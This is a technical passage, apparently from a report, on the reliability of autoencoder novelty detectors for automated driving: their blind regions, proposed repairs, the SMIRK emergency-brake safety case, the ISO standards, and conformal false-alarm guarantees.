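Most of the detectors described so far depend on the assumption that an autoencoder trained on familiar data rebuilds unfamiliar data badly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) argue in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that this assumption is false. They prove that the simplest autoencoders rebuild some inputs perfectly at any distance from the training data, and they find related failures in networks trained on handwritten digits. Failures like these would cause a detector in a vehicle to miss unfamiliar inputs.

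### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Reconstruction error can miss a novel input even in the thermometer example. The point (100, 100) has an error of 0, so a fire that heated both thermometers equally would pass as normal.

The proof extends this to inputs of any length. In a linear autoencoder, the encoder multiplies the input by one matrix and the decoder multiplies the code by another. If the input has n numbers and the code has d, training that reaches the lowest possible error produces a projection onto a flat d-dimensional subspace, the one that fits the training data best. Let the columns of a matrix V be d directions that span this subspace, each of length one and at right angles to the others, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. With the input x written as a row and the data centred on zero, the reconstruction is

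x̂ = xVVᵀ

Now take any point in the subspace. It has the form a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers, and its reconstruction is

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is exactly zero, however large c is. Bouman and Heskes start at the outer edge of the training data and move outward within the subspace, so the distance to every training point can grow without limit while the error remains zero. In the thermometer example, V is the single direction (1, 1)/√2, and c = 100√2 gives the point (100, 100).

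If the data are not centred on zero, the layers need added constants, but these only shift the subspace. A shorter code does not help, because even a code of one number leaves an infinite line of points that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. More training data does not help either, because it changes the angle of the subspace but not its extent.

### What nonlinear units change

Practical autoencoders are not linear, but many use ReLU units and therefore behave like linear autoencoders far enough out in any direction, as the ReLU classifiers do in Hein and colleagues' proof.

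The linear proof does not carry over completely, because the encoder and decoder may not match in that outer region. Suppose a ReLU autoencoder rebuilds equal thermometer readings exactly up to 25 degrees but reproduces only 98 percent of any excess above 25. It rebuilds (100, 100) as (98.5, 98.5), which gives a score of 2.25. With a threshold of 0.2, it would raise an alarm at 100 degrees but accept equal readings up to about 47 degrees. The blind region is finite but much larger than the range of the training data.

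Bouman and Heskes found low-error regions outside the training data in small autoencoders with two-dimensional inputs and a one-dimensional code. They used 100 training points per cluster and marked every area where the mean squared error was below 0.1. With a single cluster, a ReLU autoencoder had a low-error area well outside the data, where errors were lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Data along a curve produced even larger low-error areas. With two clusters, there was also a low-error area in the gap between them.

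Sigmoid units did better. A sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a weighted sum of sigmoids can only reach a limited range, and the reconstruction error has to rise as an input moves far outside that range. For a single cluster, the low-error area ended about where the data did. With two clusters, however, the sigmoids that rebuilt each cluster overlapped, and a strip between the clusters had lower errors than many of the training points. Deep sigmoid networks are also hard to train because the signal that adjusts the weights shrinks as it passes back through the layers, which is one reason engineers mostly use ReLU units.

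### Images that the autoencoder rebuilds better than any real digit

Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so no image can be infinitely far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes therefore tested whether the fault also occurs with MNIST images. Their autoencoder had ReLU units in most layers, a sigmoid at the output and a code of only two numbers, which let them map the whole latent space. They laid a grid over this space, decoded each grid point into an artificial image, then passed that image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error.

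| Digits in training | Constructed image | Its error | Lowest error on a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | a shape that resembles no particular digit | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | a mixture of a 0 and a 1 | 0.022 | 1.61 |

Any threshold that accepts even the best-rebuilt training image also accepts the constructed one.

The size of the gap is less alarming than it looks. The decoder generated the constructed images, so it can produce them. Real digits contain details that a two-number code cannot hold, which keeps their errors well above zero. A decoded image of an ordinary 4 might also score far lower than any handwritten 4. The experiment proves that no usable threshold catches every non-digit, but it does not show that a camera would ever record one of these images. An attacker might produce one on purpose, though, as Bouman and Heskes warn.

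Low error outside the bulk of the training data can also be desirable. The autoencoder trained on 0 and 1 had another low-error area at the edge of the ones, where training images were few. Images decoded from this area showed steeply slanted ones. A detector should accept these because they are still ones, though rare.

The blind regions were also unstable. How easily Bouman and Heskes could find one depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. In some cases a region disappeared after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and reappeared after the next. Ordinary validation may not reveal a blind region, because it measures the error on familiar images held out of training. Two copies of an autoencoder can have the same validation error although only one has a blind region. A developer who retrains the autoencoder after each alarm may therefore close one blind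 region and open another.

### How often real novelties pass

Defenders of the method can fairly object that constructed images don't show how often an autoencoder misses naturally occurring novelties. Some results on real images support the defenders. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time and treated the other nine as novel. Reconstruction error alone reached an AUROC of 0.989 when the known digit was 0 and 0.999 when it was 1.

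Asad, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, also used one known digit, but combined the reconstruction error with an estimate of how probable the code is. They report F1 scores between 0.972 and 0.989. F1 combines the share of a detector's positive decisions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. If known images count as positive, a detector that accepts every image as known scores 0.947 when a tenth of the test images are novel. The most informative result is therefore the one for a test set that was half novel, where Asad and colleagues scored 0.972 and accepting every image would score 0.667.

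However, a single known digit is an easy case. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) withheld each digit in turn and trained on the other nine. A plain autoencoder's AUROC averaged 0.677, with 0.902 when the withheld digit was 8, 0.537 when it was 9 and 0.131 when it was 1. An AUROC so far below 0.5 means that the autoencoder usually reconstructed the unfamiliar 1s better than the familiar digits.

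Photographs gave similar results. After training on CIFAR-10, the autoencoder separated random noise from familiar photographs perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.175 for house numbers and 0.006 for images of a single shade of grey. A grey image almost always had a lower reconstruction error than a familiar photograph. This pattern also fits the plain indoor track that one of Chen and colleagues' autoencoders accepted as familiar.

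Nobody searched the latent space for these images, so they are better evidence against the method than the constructed digits, as are the 83 percent of withheld digits that Rausch and colleagues' plain autoencoder missed. They also show that the misses are systematic, since a plain autoencoder tends to accept images that are simpler than its training data or made of familiar parts. A low average miss rate can therefore hide a kind of object that the detector almost always misses.

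### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the autoencoder learns an identity shortcut, meaning that it copies any input it is given. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that an autoencoder cannot copy every input if its code has fewer than half as many numbers as the layer before it. This is because later layers cannot restore information that the code has lost.

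The reply rules out an autoencoder that copies every input, but a detector can also fail if its autoencoder accurately reproduces only some novel inputs. For example, the thermometer autoencoder distorts (3, 1) but reproduces (100, 100). Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code partly to prevent the autoencoder from learning to copy every input, but the failures still occurred.

Code length still matters. With 0 as the known digit, Denouden and colleagues' AUROC fell from 0.989 with 8 numbers in the code to 0.944 with 64 and 0.854 with 128. If the code is too short, however, the autoencoder distorts familiar images as well. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, found that adjusting the code length was the most effective way to improve an autoencoder, but that developers still find the best length from test results. This requires examples of novelties, and not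 needing them was one of the method's main attractions.

A second explanation is that known and novel images share low-level features, such as the pen strokes in Rausch and colleagues' digits. Yoon and colleagues point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. Their autoencoder did worst on withheld 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s, the digits most easily formed from other digits' strokes.

The third explanation concerns the gaps between groups of familiar data. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on eight clusters of points in a plane and found low errors between the clusters too. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues call a related fault "join blindness". Suppose a machine has three sensors. In one normal state only the first reading varies, and in another only the second does. A linear autoencoder that rebuilds (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) must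 also rebuild their sum, (3, 4, 0), which belongs to neither state. A nonlinear autoencoder can rebuild the two states without rebuilding such combinations, but ordinary training does not penalise it for rebuilding them, because they are absent from the training data.

The second and third explanations are compatible, since a 9 built from the strokes of a 4 and a 7 is a combination of familiar parts. Both fit the evidence better than the identity shortcut does.

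Shortening the code also did not help in a particle physics study. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, trained an autoencoder on simulated sprays of particles from top-quark collisions, each described by eight measurements. The novelties were sprays that some theories of dark matter predict. The AUROC was close to 0.5 with a code of six numbers, and codes as short as two numbers gave consistent results. The AUROC improved early in training, but with further training it fell back towards 0.5 as the error on familiar data approached its minimum.

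### Adding a distance in the latent space

The point (100, 100) has an ordinary reconstruction error but a very unusual code. If the training codes have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, a code of 100 lies 40 standard deviations from the mean. Denouden and colleagues add this information to the score:

novelty(x) = α · D_M(z) + β · ℓ(x, x̂)

Here ℓ is the reconstruction error and D_M is the Mahalanobis distance, which extends "number of standard deviations from the mean" to codes of several numbers and accounts for correlations between them. The weights α and β, set using only familiar images, put the two terms on a similar scale.

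Denouden and colleagues compared the two scores using the code length that worked best for reconstruction error alone. The combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten known digits. The AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.836 when the known digit was 8, for example, but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 when it was 5.

Checking both the code and the reconstruction error narrows the range of possible misses. An input with a familiar code and a low error must closely resemble, pixel by pixel, an image that the decoder produces from a familiar code. But a few pixels can still change the meaning of an image, as in Rausch and colleagues' comparison of a 3 with an 8.

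A single mean also works badly when there are several known classes. If the codes of one class cluster around −10 and those of another around 10, their mean is 0, in the gap between them. A mixture of the two classes would be closer to that mean than any real member of either. Denouden and colleagues tested only one known class at a time and left several classes to future work. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) goes further and favours using autoencoders to produce representations rather than to detect novelty directly. A method that draws a boundary around each group of familiar codes could exclude the gap, but it would still accept a novel input whose code falls inside a boundary.

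### Giving the decoder only stored codes

Gong and colleagues proposed a different repair in 2019, a memory module that stores typical codes from the training data. The decoder receives a mixture of these codes instead of the input's own code. If the stored thermometer codes are 18, 20 and 22, the decoder cannot produce anything above (22, 22), so the point (100, 100) scores 78², or 6,084.

However, the module raises the error on familiar inputs that differ from the stored ones. An ordinary warm day with readings of (25, 25) also comes out as (22, 22) at best and scores 9, so a developer has to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold. Yoon and colleagues criticise the method for this loss of accuracy, as do Bouman and Heskes, who add that the module makes the network considerably harder to train and tune.

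### Training against well-rebuilt non-data

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues changes the training objective itself. It turns the reconstruction error ℓ(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant that sets how sharply the density falls as the error grows, and Ω makes the total probability equal one. Because the total is fixed, a low error on unfamiliar inputs leaves less probability for the training data. Maximising the probability of the training data therefore penalises low errors elsewhere.

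Nobody can calculate Ω directly for images, so each training step uses samples. The step starts from an image the decoder can produce and repeatedly changes it to lower the reconstruction error, with some random noise added. It then adjusts the weights to lower the error on real training images and raise it on the images it found. If the autoencoder rebuilds some non-digit well, the search should eventually find it, and training then removes the fault.

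The average AUROC for withheld digits rose from 0.677 to 0.955, and the AUROC for a withheld 1 rose from 0.131 to 0.919. For autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.175 to 0.920. These gains on natural novelties are large, but they depend on how the search starts. With two older sampling methods, which start from training images or from earlier samples, the averages for withheld digits were 0.679 and 0.682, almost the same as the plain autoencoder's 0.677.

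The CMS Collaboration found further problems when it applied the method to particle data. At first the errors on both training data and samples grew uncontrollably. A modified objective stopped this, but after about 4,000 epochs the region of low error began to spread beyond the training data again, and detection worsened. The change was not visible in the training objective, because the average errors on the samples and the training data still matched.

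The collaboration addressed this by comparing where the samples lie instead of how large their errors are. It used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. Training that minimised this distance directly was stable, and detection was best at the point in training where the distance was smallest. A developer can therefore decide when to stop training without any examples of novelties. Detection was equally good when every layer had more units than the input had numbers, so the short code was no longer necessary.

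Calculating the distance can make training up to ten times slower, although the finished autoencoder runs as fast as an ordinary one. For cameras, the number of values in each image is a greater obstacle. The error in estimating the distance from n samples can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of values in an input. At that rate, halving the error takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many samples for the eight particle measurements, and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many for a 784-pixel MNIST image. The CMS Collaboration suggests an approximation that avoids this problem, but its tests cover only the eight measurements.

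### Training on disturbed images

Yamaç and colleagues use deliberately disturbed copies of familiar images in place of sampling. Let s be a familiar image, s̃ a disturbed copy and ŝ the autoencoder's reconstruction of that copy. With d(·,·) as the distance between two images, their "push and pull" method adds this term to the ordinary training objective:

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

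The first part pulls the reconstruction towards the clean image, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed one by a margin that grows with the size of the disturbance. This autoencoder can then be frozen and a second one trained on its codes in the same way, to remove unfamiliar combinations that the first still rebuilds.

They tested this on the digits 4, 5 and 7 that Bouman and Heskes used, with the other seven digits as natural novelties. A reproduction of Bouman and Heskes's autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.866. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised it to 0.893, and the best version with all the additions reached 0.929. More than 40 percent of the improvement came from the longer code alone.

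The two-stage model still missed many images of some digits. At a threshold exceeded by about 3 percent of familiar images, its image error flagged 95 percent of the zeros and 97 percent of the twos, but only 12 percent of the ones and 10 percent of the nines. A second score, based on how much the inner autoencoder changed the code, flagged 58 percent of the ones. It helped little with the nines, 87 percent of which passed both checks.

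The method did much better with changes in appearance. Yamaç and colleagues trained on sharp, clean photographs and tested on images with blur, rain, noise and underwater haze. A plain autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.504, while the two-stage model averaged 0.941, although the training disturbances included neither rain nor underwater images. This suggests that in a vehicle the method would be more useful for detecting bad weather than unknown objects.

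The mathematical guarantee covers only the disturbances used in training. If those are small changes to thermometer readings around 20 degrees, for example, the guarantee does not cover the error at (100, 100), because none of the disturbed readings come near that point.

### Searching a finished autoencoder

Because these repairs leave some failures in place, Bouman and Heskes advise users at least to search a trained autoencoder for images that it rebuilds well but should not. Trying 100 values for each number in the code takes 10,000 trials if the code has two numbers, but would take 10¹⁴ for the seven-number code of Rausch and colleagues' best autoencoder. For longer codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest starting from some code and adjusting it step by step, within set limits, to lower the error. Such a search can prove that a blind region exists, but not that there is none. The developer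 also has to repeat it after every retraining.

A person also has to interpret each image that the search finds. The slanted 1 and the shape that resembled no digit both had low errors, and only a person looking at them could tell that the detector should accept the first and reject the second. For a road scene, that person would have to decide whether the car can still handle an odd-looking street.

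## Why an unexplained detector is hard to use in a safety argument

A manufacturer that wants to put an autoencoder in a car needs both good test results and a safety case, which is an argument that the car is acceptably safe. Hodge and colleagues call safety cases the most widely used way of deciding whether an autonomous system is safe enough.

An autoencoder is hard to use in a safety argument for four reasons. No specification defines which inputs are known, nobody can list all the novel ones for testing, and the alarm threshold does not follow from any hazard. The detector is also an unverified neural network, often trained on the same data as the network it monitors. Explaining the detector's decisions would help with all four problems but would not solve any of them on its own.

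### What a safety case must show

Safety engineers start from hazards, the ways a system could cause harm. They write requirements that limit each hazard, then work out what each component must do for the system to meet them. For an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, one hazard is that the car does not detect a person and drives on. A requirement might be that the vision network misses at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. The evidence could be a test on images not used in training, and one assumption behind it might be that the car drives in daylight.

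In the safety argument, a novelty detector checks whether assumptions such as daylight still hold while the vehicle is on the road. It can also contribute to an accident, so it needs its own requirements and evidence.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electronics in cars, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* excludes nominal performance from its scope, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. A network that runs as its developers built it but misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in this sense. The published edition dates from 2018, and a 12-week ballot on a new draft of Part 8 began on 14 October 2026.

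ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification has gaps or the system performs too poorly, even though nothing is broken. Developers must test the hazardous situations they know about and estimate how likely the car is to meet unknown ones. ISO began work on a draft of the next edition in July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It applies when AI performs a function and also when AI serves as a safety mechanism, so it covers an autoencoder that guards another network. It gives principles for building a safety argument for each project, because the uses of AI are too varied and change too fast for detailed requirements. A manufacturer therefore cannot look up an acceptable miss rate for a novelty detector and has to justify its own.

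Explanation is optional under this specification. In a draft, ISO (2024) listed saliency maps and interpretable latent features in an annex of possible measures, and such annexes give guidance rather than requirements. ISO has since marked the specification for revision, and in October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will set general requirements within a new series of standards.

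None of these documents sets out the steps for building the argument in a particular project. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that the University of York published in 2021, supplies much of this detail. Its six stages run from defining the scope of the argument to deploying the model, and produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. Testers must use data that had no influence on training. Hodge and colleagues, also at York, still drew on AMLAS for the development process in their 2025 review.

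### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, and presents the complete safety case. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. Its operational design domain is deliberately small: rural roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

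The system reacts when its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network, then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks that part of the image, and a few fixed rules exclude impossible cases such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

An alarm from the autoencoder cancels the braking and leaves the driver in control. A false alarm therefore makes SMIRK ignore a real person, while a missed novelty can make the car brake hard for a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues call the second hazard "ghost braking" and consider both potentially fatal. They expect that the driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK missed but cannot counteract ghost braking.

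The autoencoder initially received the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object on the road barely changed the average error because most pixels showed background. The final version receives only the area around the detected object and compresses it by about 97 percent, to 1,024 numbers. It raises an alarm when the mean squared error exceeds 0.004.

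Borg and colleagues switched the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people. They also decided that an object flagged once would count as novel in every later frame, so one false alarm on a pedestrian can stop SMIRK from braking for that person at all.

The development data contained three simulated people: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. Engineers who had not built the model then tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, and used cubes and pyramids as novel objects.

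| Result on the independent test images | Pedestrian network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image within 80 m (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Miss rate within 50 m (limit 7%) | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The autoencoder rejected every shape that the pedestrian network had mistaken for a person, and without it SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false detections. But it also rejected 2,762 images in which the network had correctly found a pedestrian, nine for every false detection it removed. The ratio is this high partly because 97 percent of the test images showed a pedestrian and few showed novel objects. The miss rate still stayed below its limit.

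Of the 2,762 added misses, 92 percent were images of the construction worker, the only man in the test data. All of them were within 50 metres of the car. In their log of known errors, Borg and colleagues list partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's trouble at close range, but not the construction worker.

They also tested the whole system in 38 simulated drives and repeated these with random changes of up to 10 percent. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original drives with a pedestrian, it always braked as soon as the radar warned of a collision within four seconds, and it avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

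The safety case arranges its claims in a tree, in which narrower claims or evidence support each broader claim. One claim is that SMIRK rejects inputs unlike its training data. The evidence listed directly under it is the "safety cage", which consists of the autoencoder and the checks around it. The safety cage also supports the claims that SMIRK monitors wrong inputs and outputs sufficiently and responds to them acceptably.

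The claim is that the detector works, but citing the detector as evidence shows only that SMIRK has one. Another branch of the tree cites the simulated drives, which provide some of the missing support. However, the drives included only four kinds of shape, while the requirement covers every false detection that is unlike the training data and states no acceptable miss rate.

### Nothing specifies which inputs are known

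An engineer can specify that a temperature sensor is valid from −40 to 150 degrees, and a short program can check each reading. A camera's specification relies on words such as "clear daylight" and "pedestrian", which nobody can translate into a list of permitted pixel values. The training images therefore serve as the specification, and the autoencoder accepts whatever it has learned to rebuild.

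The construction worker shows how the two can conflict. Borg and colleagues expect male road workers among the pedestrians in SMIRK's domain, and the system is required to identify people whatever their appearance. But the training data included no workers, so an autoencoder that flags him as unfamiliar is doing what its developers trained it to do. Whether the alarm is correct depends on whether "known" refers to the domain or to the training images.

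If a map of the reconstruction error showed that the worker's clothes caused the alarms, the developers could add examples of similar clothes to the training data. They would still have to decide which other clothes the detector should accept. Even with a complete description of what the autoencoder accepts, they would need a specification to compare it with, and they have not written one yet.

The fault is also visible without an explanation, because Borg and colleagues reported errors separately for men, women and children, and these counts show that something went wrong with the only man. An explanation would be more useful for groups that nobody thought to count separately.

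### Tests cannot cover inputs that nobody can list

In the simulator, Borg and colleagues could list every possible novelty, because only scripted objects appear on the road. They used five shapes. For the drives with shapes, they chose four of the five and varied the starting point, distance and speeds, which gave 324 combinations. Thirteen drives were enough to include every pair of values at least once.

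This method needs a list of values for each property, but a real road can contain a loose mattress, a person in a carnival costume or a vehicle designed after the list was written. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator offers very little variety in non-pedestrian objects. Hodge and colleagues say more generally that developers cannot fully specify open-world data at design time or test it exhaustively.

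When engineers find a region with too little data, they often narrow the operational design domain. Excluding snow, for example, removes the need for evidence about snowy roads. But unexpected events, such as a mattress falling off a truck, can still happen within the narrower domain.

Explanation would give engineers some grounds for extending test results to objects they have not tested. If a detector rejects an orange traffic cone because the cone has no head or legs, it will probably reject a grey barrel too. If it rejects the cone because of its colour, it may accept the barrel and reject a person in an orange jacket. The detector rejects the cone in both cases, so the test result alone does not show which feature caused the alarm.

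Such an extension is still a prediction, and engineers would need to test it on barrels and jackets. Explanation helps them choose informative tests but does not identify every test they need.

### A pixel error does not measure danger

A safety engineer can use a speed limit of 70 kilometres per hour and a given braking force to calculate a car's braking distance, and therefore how early the car must react to a hazard. The engineer has no similar way to derive a detector's error threshold, such as a mean squared error of 0.004, from the requirement "do not hit pedestrians".

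Borg and colleagues set that value so that the autoencoder would reject roughly as many validation images as there were novel ones. This rule has a hidden consequence. Suppose there are N novel images, of which the detector misses M, and it raises F false alarms on familiar ones. It rejects N − M + F images in total. Setting this equal to N gives

F = M

The rule therefore produces as many false alarms as missed novelties. The hazard analysis does not support this balance, because the two errors lead to different hazards and the driver can correct one much more easily than the other.

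The threshold is also based on few novel examples. Cylinders, the only novel objects in the development data, appeared in 0.23 percent of its images. If they were equally common among the 27,843 validation images, about 64 of those images contained cylinders.

The pedestrian network's threshold has a clearer origin. Borg and colleagues set its confidence limit at 0.448 to keep false detections on development data at 0.1 percent per image, a requirement meant to limit ghost braking. Developers could choose an autoencoder's threshold in the same way, by measuring how often the whole system makes each dangerous error at different settings. They would not need to explain the autoencoder's decisions, but the result would only be as good as the test data. The pedestrian network's false detection rate exceeded the 0.1 percent limit on the independent test images.

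The limits in the requirements also need a justification, because tracing a threshold back to a limit does not show that the limit is safe. Borg and colleagues took their target of 93 percent accuracy from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that SMIRK could meet it.

A map of where the reconstruction error is large would not solve this problem, because the score would still be an average over pixels. To derive a threshold from a hazard, developers need a score that the hazard analysis can use, such as the probability that braking would be wrong. They would have to build a different detector, or at least add a step that converts the error into such a probability.

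### Using one neural network to check another

The argument for a detector often assumes that it will catch the guarded network's failures. The chance that both fail on a novel input is

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(detector misses, given that the network fails)

Suppose the network and the detector each fail on one novel input in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail on one novel input in a hundred. If the detector misses exactly the inputs the network fails on, both fail on one in ten, and the detector adds no protection. Testing the two separately can't distinguish these cases, because the individual error rates are the same in both.

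The guarded network and the detector can fail together if they share training data. For example, if the training images include shop-window mannequins labelled as pedestrians, the network learns to detect mannequins as people and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct them well. The car then brakes for a mannequin, and the detector raises no alarm.

Hodge and colleagues say that a detector outside the guarded network provides independent predictions. The two networks do compute their outputs separately, each with its own weights, but this does not make their errors statistically independent. Both of SMIRK's networks learned from the same development data.

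SMIRK's results are still somewhat reassuring, because the autoencoder flagged every shape that the pedestrian network mistook for a pedestrian in the independent test. But those shapes were all pyramids, and the data included only 20 simulated pyramid crossings, so the many images of them are far from independent trials. A plain pyramid is also an easier test than a mannequin.

Explaining both networks might reveal that they rely on the same feature, such as the outline of a head. Developers could then use different training data or another kind of sensor for the detector. However, they can measure how often the detector also fails when the guarded network does only by testing it on inputs where the guarded network fails.

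### What the York review says about assuring detectors

Hodge and colleagues found little work on verifying novelty detectors for safety-critical use. They note that neural networks usually lack the theoretical guarantees that certification needs, and they ask for standard metrics and for comparison data beyond images. They also criticise researchers who treat a high detection rate as proof of safety. A detector that is right 99 percent of the time can still contribute to serious accidents when it is wrong.

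They also warn that most research measures how novel inputs affect the learned component, not the whole vehicle. This matters for SMIRK because of its rule for flagged objects. The autoencoder added misses in about 3 percent of the images within 50 metres. If SMIRK checked a person in 40 frames and each had an independent 3 percent chance of a false alarm, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or 70 percent, of people at least once. Real errors cluster in similar frames, and the simulated drives showed no such effect, but a rate per image cannot rule it out.

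A safety argument also needs evidence that the detector runs fast enough. Few of the papers that Hodge and colleagues reviewed report how long their detectors take, and even fewer consider the longest possible time. Borg and colleagues report a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 51.6, which is comfortably fast enough for ten images per second. But that maximum is only the longest time they observed, and they do not prove that the detector can never take longer.

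In their review, Hodge and colleagues expect explanation to show when safety assumptions no longer hold, help developers fill gaps in the training data and supply evidence for the safety case. They describe these benefits in general terms and do not measure them. They also caution that explanations must suit the people who use them, and a map of pixel errors that helps a developer may mean little to an assessor.

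### The case for accepting a detector nobody can explain

Engineers already accept some components on the evidence of past operation, which ISO 26262 Part 8 provides for as a "proven in use argument". Supporters of unexplained detectors can extend this reasoning. They can argue that an assessor needs to know how often the car will cause harm, and that this depends on how often the networks fail and what the car does after an alarm, not on how well anyone understands the detector.

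The argument is strongest when developers measure the safety of the whole car instead of the detector alone. Ordinary driving includes novel situations at their natural frequency, so nobody has to list them or define which inputs are known. Developers can adjust the threshold based on its measured effect on accidents and near misses. The car's record also includes cases where both networks fail together.

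SMIRK gives this view some support. Neither of its networks explains its output, but Borg and colleagues could still state requirements, test them independently and find the uneven errors by counting. The fallback is also reasonable for a driver-assistance system, because the driver is already steering and can brake. A fallback as safe as the cautious mode of Richter and Roy's robot would strengthen the case.

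It is hard to show by test driving that dangerous failures are rare, because so many hours are required. If a car drives N hours without a dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N per hour, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million hours takes about 3 million hours without a failure, or a thousand cars driving eight hours a day for a year. Statistical methods can control false alarms on familiar data with far fewer examples, but they do not limit how many novelties the detector misses.

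The record also applies only to the version that produced it. Retraining can create new blind regions in an autoencoder, and designs such as the dependability cage rely on retraining after alarms. Every update would then require either millions more hours or another reason to believe the old results still hold. A measured record can replace explanation for a detector that stays the same for years and has a harmless fallback, but an assessor would need more than the record for a driverless car that is updated frequently and has no safe place to stop.

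## The case for statistical guarantees without explanation

Guaranteeing a limit on how often an autoencoder raises false alarms takes far less data than showing that accidents are rare, which requires millions of hours of test driving. Conformal testing can guarantee this limit using about a hundred familiar images, and the proof does not depend on how the detector computes its score. The technique does not guarantee a limit on how often the detector misses novel images, and most of the disagreement about it concerns how much that matters.

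### A bound from 99 images

The developers set aside m familiar images that played no part in training and compute their scores. These are the calibration images. For each new image, the monitor computes a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (m + 1)

A small p-value means that few of the familiar images used for calibration had a reconstruction error as high as the new image's. For example, if a new image has an error of 0.031 and 3 of the 99 calibration images have errors at least that large, then p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04. A monitor that raises an alarm when p is at most 0.05 flags the image, while one with a limit of 0.01 accepts it.

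The proof assumes that the 100 images are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The score of a familiar new image is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Its p-value is 0.05 or less only if its score is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. In general, a monitor that raises an alarm at p ≤ α flags a familiar image with a probability of at most α. Ties only make the p-value larger and alarms rarer.

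This argument requires only that one fixed function scores all 100 images in the same way, which is why the autoencoder must not have trained on the calibration images. It holds whatever the autoencoder's weights are and however well it works. The number of calibration images also limits how small the p-value can be. With 50, the smallest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a monitor with a limit of 0.01 would never raise an alarm.

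The 1 percent false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. A set of 99 images may happen to contain few difficult ones, and about one set in seven gives a true rate above 2 percent (0.98⁹⁹ = 0.135). With 9,999 calibration images, the true rate usually lies between 0.8 and 1.2 percent.

### Why a rate per frame is not enough

Even with a 1 percent limit on false alarms, a monitor that checks ten frames per second can raise about 360 of them an hour. To reduce that to one an hour, or one in 36,000 frames, the developers would need a limit of 1/36,000 and at least 35,999 calibration images. With 35,999, the monitor would flag a frame only if it scored higher than every one of those familiar images, so it would miss many novelties.

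Real novelties usually last for more than one frame, so a monitor can combine the evidence over time. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* describes a common way of doing this, the conformal martingale, as the capital of a bettor who gambles against the hypothesis that the data come from one unchanging source. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each frame by

ε · p^(ε−1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar data, the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the game is fair.

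The monitor raises an alarm if the capital ever reaches 1/α. For α = 0.01 the limit is 100, which three frames in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would exceed, since 5³ = 125. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most α however long the monitor runs. To see why, suppose bettors stop on reaching 100. Because the game is fair, their average final capital cannot exceed 1, but it would if more than 1 percent of them finished with 100.

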